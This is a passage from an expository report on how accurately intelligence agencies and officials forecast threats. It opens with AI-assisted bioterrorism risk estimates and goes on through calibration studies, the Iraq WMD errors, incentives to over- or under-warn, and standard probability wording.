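Newer models may help more. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could. People may learn to use them better, or the models may need less prompting. But AISI found in 2025 that models still struggled to complete one important kind of genetic design from start to finish, though they had become good at parts of it.

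There is still little evidence that anyone is trying to use AI to make biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using Claude for biological work that could have weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that any of these people intended harm. MI5 now has an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which may know of cases that are not public.

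Governments can also make materials harder to get. The first panel's median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when panelists assumed that AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Britain published guidance on such screening in October 2024, but EconoTimes reports that it is still voluntary. The barrier that British officials called almost certain to remain until 2025 therefore depends partly on their own actions.

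A separate model shows how much the estimates depend on laboratory skill. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. GovAI estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The laboratory trial's results fall far short of establishing the first assumption, but they do not rule it out for later models.

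Repeating the trial with newer models would test these estimates much sooner than waiting for an epidemic. The second panel's median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the epidemic risk at 0.7%.

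## What large samples of intelligence forecasts show

Famous warnings are a biased sample of official forecasts. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 forecasts and 940 turn out right. If the public remembers one in four of the errors but only one in a hundred of the successes, it will remember 15 errors and about nine successes, and the agency will look wrong more often than right. A fair test has to score every forecast, or a sample chosen without regard to whether the forecasts were right.

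Intelligence agencies seldom check how accurate their forecasts are. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that American agencies reviewed conspicuous failures and graded reports on their sourcing and reasoning, but had never systematically measured accuracy. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis from 2005 to 2008, wrote that it was impossible to tell how well individual analysts or units performed.

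### The Canadian forecasts

The best data come from a Canadian government unit, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 of the unit's analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal drafts, on a nine-point scale from zero to ten out of ten, but the finished reports expressed probabilities only in words. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that seeing the numbers reminded analysts what those words were supposed to mean.

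The researchers started with every judgement in the reports and removed those they could not score.

| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Forecasts with no "if" attached | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two specialists from outside the division decided whether the events had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them.

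The analysts did very well. They put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Stating the observed frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The difference breaks down as follows:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The score includes a credit of 0.182 for discrimination and a penalty of 0.016 for poor calibration. Even with perfect calibration, the score would have been 0.058, because some events were hard to tell apart in advance.

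Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. On average, the stated probabilities were about eight percentage points too close to 50%. The median gap was 11 points for harder forecasts and four for easier ones, which is unusual because people generally become more overconfident as questions get harder. It was seven points for forecasts that mattered more to policy and four for the rest. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were being careful where a mistake would have the worst consequences. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so analysts were not simply avoiding commitment by choosing probabilities near 50%.

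The obvious reason to doubt this result is that it leaves out many forecasts. About 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague for the coders to judge clearly whether the event had happened. Another 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no numerical probability because they used words such as "could" and "might". Mandel and Barnes rescored the set with partial outcomes for the first group, which raised the Brier score to 0.090, and with a probability of 50% for the second, which raised it to 0.097. Under a harsher test, which gives all of these roughly 750 forecasts a squared gap of 0.25, as if the analysts had known nothing, the overall score would be about 0.13. That is still far better than 0.240, so the exclusions make the analysts look somewhat more accurate but cannot explain their success.

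In their later, larger study, Mandel and Barnes converted the analysts' words for probability into numbers where they could and again found good discrimination, good calibration and underconfidence. They also tested whether the analysts had done well by choosing easy topics. Key judgements, the headline conclusions of a report, did as well as the rest. Forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more, which should have been the easiest, showed poorer discrimination than the others.

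These scores measure the accuracy of what the analysts meant, which may differ from what their readers understood. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the probability words for themselves.

### Correcting underconfidence with a formula

If an agency's forecasts are consistently too timid, someone can correct them after the analysts have finished. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

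t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is above 1, every forecast except 50% moves towards zero or 100%. They tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and got the best calibration with 2.2.

The formula in effect raises the odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or about 92%. In the same way, 60% becomes 71% and 90% becomes 99%.

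The correction cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. When the results were rounded to the unit's nine-point scale so that analysts could use them, the gap was 4.6 points. The overall Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and so cannot help analysts distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

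Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve a little less. They advised other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without studying them first. Even in Canada, the correction could backfire if experienced readers had already learned to treat the unit's "likely" as "very likely", because the forecast would then be corrected twice.

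### Forecasts in American reports

In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) of MITRE, a non-profit research company, scored 144 forecasts. They had no internal numbers, so they asked readers to infer probabilities from ten published documents. Calibration was reasonable, with slight overconfidence, although the researchers had expected to find that analysts had an illusion of accuracy. Of 34 events that readers put at about 80%, 28 happened (82%), as did seven of the 15 put at 60% (47%).

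They also looked for signs that forecasts had changed the events they predicted, as defenders of *World at Risk* might argue its warning did, and found none. This is weak evidence about terrorism warnings because eight of the ten documents came from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's, whose forecasts about Iran, Sudan and South Africa were less likely to prompt a government response.

In 2012, Lehner and colleagues extended the work to fourteen documents and 187 scored forecasts. The typical calibration gap was 11 points, but discrimination looked poor, because events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%, compared with 74% for events that did.

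The researchers attributed much of this to which forecasts authors choose to publish. Authors leave out the obvious and prefer to describe what is likely, so 61% of the forecasts had probabilities between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75% forecasts would show no discrimination and have a Brier score of about 0.19. The Canadian analysts' much lower score may therefore partly reflect a wider mix of likely and unlikely events.

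Forecasts in a later American sample did much worse. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several agencies had helped to write. Readers again inferred the probabilities.

| Inferred probability | Forecasts | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% |
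| 40–60% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% |

Except at the bottom of the scale, the reports seemed to make events sound far more likely than they were. This may be partly because the researchers wrote questions that were narrower than the warnings. In their invented example, a warning that one group "might" confront another became a question about at least 100 deaths within a week. But the forecasts did no better on the 28 questions that kept the reports' own loose wording.

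The readers may also have introduced errors. They made their own forecasts before reading each report, and the commentary *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) showed that these forecasts were strongly correlated with the probabilities they then attributed to the report. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the reports were unclear, but weaker evidence that their authors were overconfident.

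### Quick answers from 1,900 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) uses 63,130 judgements collected from 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians, some from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies.

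Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts, such as the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022. Calibration is measured the same way for both types of judgement.

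Only 57% of the statements that officials rated as 90% likely to be true were true. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated higher were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. This overconfidence was at least as strong in the forecasts as in the factual questions.

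The officials who answered in words were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, whereas the British yardstick reserves that phrase for probabilities of at least 95%. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman had found similar biases among students and financial professionals.

The officials also leaned towards false positives, meaning they were too ready to believe false statements. Friedman tested this by giving different people opposite versions of the same question. Half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and half estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the sum was above 100% for 244 of them.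 Officials may therefore put the chance of terrorists using a new weapon higher when asked how likely it is to happen than when asked how likely it is not to happen.

### The two-minute training

Friedman also ran an experiment in which 689 randomly chosen officials read a short account of how earlier groups had done before taking the survey, while another 643 took the survey without it. The account included a calibration chart and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

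| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Average distance from 50% | 28 points | 23 points |

About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The improvement was large for two minutes of reading, but the trained group still scored worse on average than it would have by answering 50% every time. The reading closed about two-fifths of the gap to that score. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted or carried over to their work.

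The same advice would probably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse, because they were already too cautious. The next table shows that the Canadian correction would also make the answers of Friedman's officials worse. It applies the formula, with the parameter *a* set to 2.2, to three of those answers.

| Official's answer | Share true | Corrected answer | Average squared gap before | Average squared gap after |
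|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.8% | 0.266 | 0.315 |
| 80% | 55% | 95% | 0.310 | 0.411 |
| 90% | 57% | 99% | 0.354 | 0.423 |

Correcting the officials' answers would require a value of a well below 1, which pulls answers towards 50%. A value of about 0.13 would turn 90% into 57%, the share of those statements that were true. But it would also turn 10% into 43%, when only 32% of those statements were true. The formula adjusts answers above and below 50% symmetrically, so it cannot remove a lean towards false positives.

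### Why the results differ

The share of 90% judgements that proved right varies widely between the samples. The Canadian figure is an estimate from the formula, which fitted the data to within about four points.

| Sample | Judgements scored | Who gave the probability | Share true at about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes, 2014 | 1,514 | Analysts, with managers' review | About 99% |
| Lehner and colleagues, 2012 | 187 | Readers of the documents | 80% |
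| Stastny and Lehner, 2018 | 99 | Readers of the reports | 60% (three of five) |
| Friedman, 2025 | 50,408 | Individual officials | 57% |

The Canadian and NATO results can both be right because they measure different things. The Canadian analysts were regional specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, who wrote about their own subjects. Managers reviewed their forecasts, and colleagues often commented on them. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, on subjects many of them did not work on, and nothing depended on the answers. Friedman presents the officials' results as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis.

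No study has put the same questions to individuals and to a unit that writes reports to test whether the review process deserves the credit. Friedman notes that group discussion can reduce, preserve or worsen individual biases. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. More rigorous assessments tended to have more successful predictions, but rigor was only weakly linked to how precise the probabilities were. Many of the trainees' forecasts were 50–50, and these tended to be less rigorous.

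Canadian analysts could also avoid questions they could not answer by writing about something else, or by writing that an event "could" happen, which kept the forecast out of the sample. Friedman's officials had to put a probability on every statement. Survey writers may also favour facts with surprising answers, which make people look more overconfident than ordinary questions would, although Friedman got similar results from almost any subset of the statements.

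Difficulty probably matters too, even though the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts. Those forecasts were harder than the rest of the analysts' work, but they may have been easy compared with the questions in Friedman's survey. In a random pair of the harder forecasts, one about an event that happened and one about an event that did not, the analysts gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 91% of the time. Most officials in Friedman's survey did no better than if they had answered 50% to every question.

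The setting of a public warning may roughly indicate which bias to expect. Admiral Rogers's "I bet it happens before 2025" was a spoken answer to a congressman, much closer to Friedman's survey than to a Canadian report. The written American cyber assessments of the same period were more like the Canadian reports. But review does not guarantee caution. Several agencies agreed on the 1960 missile forecast, and all their estimates were far too high.

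### New technologies and rare attacks

These samples provide little evidence about warnings of emerging threats. The Canadian forecasts concerned politics and conflict in two regions and looked ahead about a year at most. Forecasts beyond six months were no less accurate than shorter ones, but that is weak evidence about five-year forecasts of AI capabilities. Friedman's surveys covered military, economic and political affairs in general. The closest large sample that Friedman cites is 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from American intelligence estimates. Those judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. The analysts could learn from earlier cases as one country after another considered the same weapon, whereas someone forecasting the first AI-assisted biological attack has no earlier cases to learn from.

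The samples also contain too few rare events to test very low probabilities. About 40% or 60% of the Canadian events happened, depending on how the analysts had phrased them. The analysts' probability scale had no step between zero and 10%, so an analyst using it would have had to record annual epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% both as zero.

Applying the Canadian correction to such risks would be dangerous. It would turn a 3% chance of a catastrophic attack into about 0.05%, and the rounded version would turn even a 10% chance into zero. Rounding down may cause only a small error in an ordinary political forecast, but it would remove the reason to prepare for an attack that could kill 100,000 people. The data behind the correction include almost nothing comparable to such an attack.

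## Why officials warn too much or too little

The officials Friedman surveyed had nothing at stake in their answers. An official deciding whether to warn the public about a new weapon has a career, an agency's budget and the government's policies at stake. These pressures can lead the official to exaggerate or stay silent, even when their private estimate is accurate.

### Blame for misses and false alarms

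Officials generally get more blame for a miss than for a false alarm. In *Judging political judgment*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suggest that analysts whose only error was failing to predict World War III should not expect public acclaim. The Brier score penalizes misses and false alarms equally, so an official who wants to avoid blame has little reason to aim for a good score.

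Suppose an official considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and thinks an attack has probability p. Staying silent has an expected cost of 9p, and warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. The official should therefore warn when:

9p > 1 − p, which means p > 10%

Nine in ten warnings issued right at this 10% threshold will be false alarms, even if the official's estimates are perfectly calibrated. Warning at this level can still be sensible, because a government may well want to prepare for a terrible attack that has a 10% chance of happening. The error is to report the 10% as if it were high. An official would be tempted to do so because the British yardstick's term for 10% is "highly unlikely", and few people would heed a warning that began with those words.

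One remedy is to have analysts estimate the probability of a threat and politicians decide how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) use the example of Vice President Dick Cheney, who reportedly found even a 1% chance of a miss on Iraqi weapons intolerable, which implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Under their proposal, politicians could defend such a view in public but could not press analysts for a higher estimate. Politicians might refuse this role, they note, because few would want to admit to any tolerance for missing a radiological bomb in an American city.

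Tetlock and Mellers assert that misses bring more blame than false alarms, but they don't measure the difference. A false alarm can also bring heavy blame when it leads to a war, as the inquiries into Iraq's weapons showed.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq admitted to large programmes when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had been working to enrich uranium. The agencies concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

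This history comes from the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up in 2004 to investigate the later errors about Iraq. A different commission wrote *World at Risk*. The WMD Commission found that the surprise of 1991 strongly influenced analysts for years afterwards.

In October 2002 U.S. intelligence agencies made the opposite error. *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated in its key judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The agencies thought they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, and cited discoveries after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. They found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical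 ones.

The main evidence for a revived nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the most nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as an Iraqi "cover story".

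According to the WMD Commission, analysts in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. Some treated contradictory information as a sign of successful concealment. An analyst who raises an estimate both when evidence is found and when it is not has no way to lower it.

The agencies' agreement also hid incompatible reasoning. The CIA's conclusion that the nuclear programme had restarted depended on the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases and activities. The summary presented this conclusion as the view of "most agencies". Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected it, arguing that the evidence was inadequate.

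British officials seem to have overcorrected too. Lord Butler's inquiry, quoted in the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), detected "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". It warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the "prevailing wisdom". The government replied that its Joint Intelligence Committee would normally present the most likely case and clearly label any worst case.

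But the memory of 1991 cannot explain the whole error, because analysts remembered it throughout the 1990s and were still fairly restrained. As late as December 2000 they saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls the agencies' public judgements "fairly reasonable" until 2002. The circumstances changed with the discovery of the tubes in 2001, the attacks of 11 September and the growing expectation of war. The surprise of 1991 probably mattered most in how analysts read ambiguous new evidence. The National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 analysts had worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

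### Swings from one error to the other

An agency can reduce its misses by warning more readily, without getting better at telling real threats from harmless activity. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which critics attack an agency for a miss and the agency lowers its threshold for warning. It then raises more false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf and raises the threshold again, which leads to another miss.

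The table illustrates this with invented agencies that each assess 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases. The figures come from the standard model of signal detection theory, in which the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for real threats and another, overlapping one for harmless cases.

| Agency | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill, warns readily | 84 | 16 | 50 |
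| Ordinary skill, warns reluctantly | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| Greater skill | 84 | 16 | 16 |

Moving between the first two rows trades 34 misses for 34 false alarms. Only a better ability to tell real threats from false ones reduces both kinds of error. Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how skilled real agencies are or how much they could improve.

The historical evidence for the cycle is suggestive but thin. American agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, then predicted far too many Soviet missiles. They also underestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 1990 and overestimated them in 2002. But if each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, both pairs would show a reversal a quarter of the time by chance. Stronger evidence comes from analysts and inquiries that reported a fear of repeating the surprise of 1991.

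Holding forecasters responsible for results is not necessarily harmful. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits. Tournament forecasters answer many questions and can learn from the results, whereas an agency that faces an inquiry after one notorious mistake is more likely to learn only not to repeat it.

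### Budgets and institutional mandates

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for claims that create more concern than an impartial reading of the evidence would justify. The theory is that an agency gains money, powers or attention from an alarming claim while the public bears most of the burden. Secrecy makes threats easier to inflate because outsiders can't check the evidence.

An agency's mandate can also lead it to give high estimates, even when it isn't seeking more money. *The Perils of Prudence*, by Nichols and Zeckhauser, describes how health regulators choose "conservative" assumptions to avoid unpleasant surprises. If one set of assumptions implies one cancer case per 100,000 people and another implies ten, most agencies would use the second, even if it were much less likely to be accurate. Suppose the lower figure has an 80% chance of being right and the higher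 one 20%. The expected risk is then 2.8 cases per 100,000 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), but the agency would report ten.

The missile gap is a partial test of the budget explanation. The Air Force, which had a large stake in spending on bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts for the later years, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. But the State Department had no missiles to buy, and it leaned towards the Air Force's figure for 1961. Budget interests may explain some of the disagreement between agencies, but they do not explain why all the forecasts were far too high.

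A request for money, like the one in the Defense Science Board's 1997 warning about cyberattacks, is also weak evidence that self-interest shaped a warning, because people who sincerely expected an attack would have asked for money too. A better test would compare forecasts of the same events by agencies that would benefit from the alarm and agencies that would not.

### Political pressure

The evidence that politicians forced intelligence analysts to exaggerate Iraq's weapons is weak. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied changing a judgement because of political pressure. The CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews, although he thought these analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history.

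But analysts may also guess what people want to hear. The same commission said some analysts felt that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. An Energy Department analyst said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not restarting its programme. In Britain, according to the British Academy, Lord Hutton's inquiry thought it possible that the prime minister's staff had "subconsciously influenced" the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee through their suggestions on the wording of a public dossier.

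The reluctance to disagree extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% of CIA analysts overall. Some of what looks like political pressure may therefore be ordinary office conformity.

### Reliance on outside sources

Officials who assess AI rely heavily on companies for access to new models and reports of misuse, which can bias their assessments in either direction. A company that sells a model may benefit from dramatic claims about what it can do. If it restricts access to the model, the same claims make its caution look necessary and may encourage rules that burden its competitors. But a company may also play down dangers to avoid regulation.

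A European police report repeated the 90% figure, which came from a seller of synthetic video. This shows how a commercial forecast can gain official authority. But interested parties can also be right. AISI's own tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims.

Warnings can be wrong when officials cannot examine their source, as happened with Iraq. Nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who made it up. The foreign intelligence service that handled him did not let the Americans question him until the spring of 2004, a year after the invasion. The WMD Commission warned that when several countries' services share reports without identifying their sources, one source can look like several independent ones. The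 same could happen if several governments base their AI warnings on a single company's announcement.

### Vague wording as protection

An official can reduce the risk of blame by writing a warning that almost no outcome would contradict. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this is rational when agencies expect blame for events nobody could have predicted.

Agencies give more respectable reasons for avoiding numbers: numbers would suggest too much rigour, words better reflect uncertainty, and probabilities do not apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers reject the first two because vague words leave readers to guess the odds. They take the third more seriously, since nobody can calculate the odds of something like the Soviet collapse from past cases. But they argue that a number can still express a degree of belief, and that scoring many such numbers shows how reliable those beliefs are.

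Their claim that agencies are protecting themselves is an inference from the incentives, and analysts who write vaguely may just be unsure. The incentives also don't always prevent precision. British officials tie many of their probability words to percentages, and the Canadian analysts recorded numbers, though only in drafts their readers did not see.

### Reasons to stay quiet

Officials who have raised false alarms may hesitate to raise another. Fear of another false alarm could also lead them to choose less extreme probabilities, and it may be one reason the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes's data cannot distinguish this fear from ordinary caution.

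Deference to policy can suppress a warning as well as strengthen one. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the WMD Commission that the chief of intelligence must be close to the president to be useful, but may lose objectivity as a result. Before the Iraq war, this closeness encouraged alarm, but it could encourage silence under a government that wanted a treaty with a hostile state or rapid growth in a new industry. Tetlock and Mellers note that conservatives often suspect liberal-leaning analysts of playing down North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes, while liberals suspect conservative-leaning analysts of exaggerating Iraq's weapons. Such suspicions don't prove bias. Critics made a similar charge about the 1995 missile estimate, but the Gates panel found no political interference.

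Officials may also worry that a warning will cause panic, reveal a secret source or give attackers ideas. These motives are hard to document because suppressed warnings leave little public record. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate, for example, omitted the judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. The omission made the public version less alarming on this point, but the agencies may only have wanted to protect their sources.

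### The cost of false alarms

Tornado warnings provide the best data on how much harm false alarms do, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) in the rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. A fall in the national rate over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

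If false alarms make people less responsive, an official should include that harm when deciding whether to warn. Suppose a miss still does nine units of harm, but lost trust raises the harm of a false alarm from one unit to three. The threshold for warning then rises from 10% to 25% (3 ÷ 12). Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms, because the effects roughly cancelled out.

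Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter or other protective action. People's beliefs about the rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and those who thought it was higher were more likely to report protecting themselves. Deaths and injuries measure harm more directly than survey answers do, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistical model did not capture.

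The percentages do not apply to warnings about new technologies. People in tornado country hear many warnings about a familiar danger and must decide within minutes whether to shelter. Warnings about AI-assisted weapons are much rarer, governments and companies have months to respond, and nobody may ever know whether a warning was false. False alarms could therefore be less damaging, because people don't notice them, or more damaging, because each of the few warnings gets more attention.

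### Exaggeration by design or honest error?

The private record on Iraq suggests that the errors were mainly honest. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had believed their judgements, and other countries' intelligence services made similar mistakes. Lord Butler found no deliberate distortion by British politicians, according to the Acronym Institute. Analysts had earlier underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949 and Iraq in 1990 because they put too much weight on the absence of evidence for a large programme.

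The public statements are harder to defend. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the classified estimate with the version the CIA released a week before Congress was to vote on the war. The public version dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, left out the confidence ratings and the dissents of named agencies, and added a phrase about possible biological attacks on the American homeland. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported a Senate committee's conclusion that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

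Some of the caveats were lost for an innocent reason. The White House had requested a public paper in May 2002, four months before the Senate asked for a classified estimate within three weeks. Officials wrote the two separately, and caveats disappeared when they tried to reconcile them. This doesn't explain the added threat as easily.

Even so, removing the caveats added less error than the classified judgement already contained. If "we judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" meant an 85% chance that Iraq had biological weapons, the squared gap between that forecast and the outcome was 0.72. The public version stated the claim as fact, which raised the gap to 1.

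The WMD Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding about the analysts does not show whether politicians represented that intelligence fairly. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that Bush administration officials went well beyond the intelligence errors by dropping uncertainties from their public statements. The gap between speeches and written assessments of cyberattacks is a milder example of the same pattern. Comparing officials' private writing with their public statements is a better test of deliberate exaggeration than checking whether the event happened, because the outcome doesn't show whether they overstated what they believed.

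Officials can also be slow to correct a mistake. In late 2003 a CIA analyst presented evidence that Curveball had lied. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he was later asked to leave the weapons centre. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 the centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme.

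## Methods that improved calibration, and methods that did not

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly. The agencies wrote that requirement into common standards in 2007, according to the National Intelligence University. Governments have relied mainly on standard probability words, which readers often misunderstand unless numbers appear beside them. In tests of accuracy, the largest gains came from picking the best forecasters, putting people in teams and combining forecasts.

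### Standard words for probability

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives US intelligence analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a percentage range, much like the British yardstick.

| American term | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
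| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington but a "realistic possibility" in London.

The directive also requires analysts to be clear about the timing and nature of an event, to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and to make difficult judgements even when they might be wrong. It requires agencies to review their reports against these standards, but not to record which forecasts came true. Analysts may also rarely use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments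 says that only a tiny percentage of them used it.

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how 924 members of the public understood the American terms. Participants read eight sentences from real intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, their range shared 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap was 53%.

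The average overlap was 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after each term. Putting the ranges in a separate table that readers could click on, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. In an earlier experiment on climate reports, readers opened such a table only about one time in eight.

This way of measuring overlap penalizes people who give a narrow range inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without that penalty and reached the same conclusion about the formats.

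*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Participants first saw NATO's five-term scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive.

| Format of the forecast | Average overlap with NATO's range |
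|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and range | 72% |
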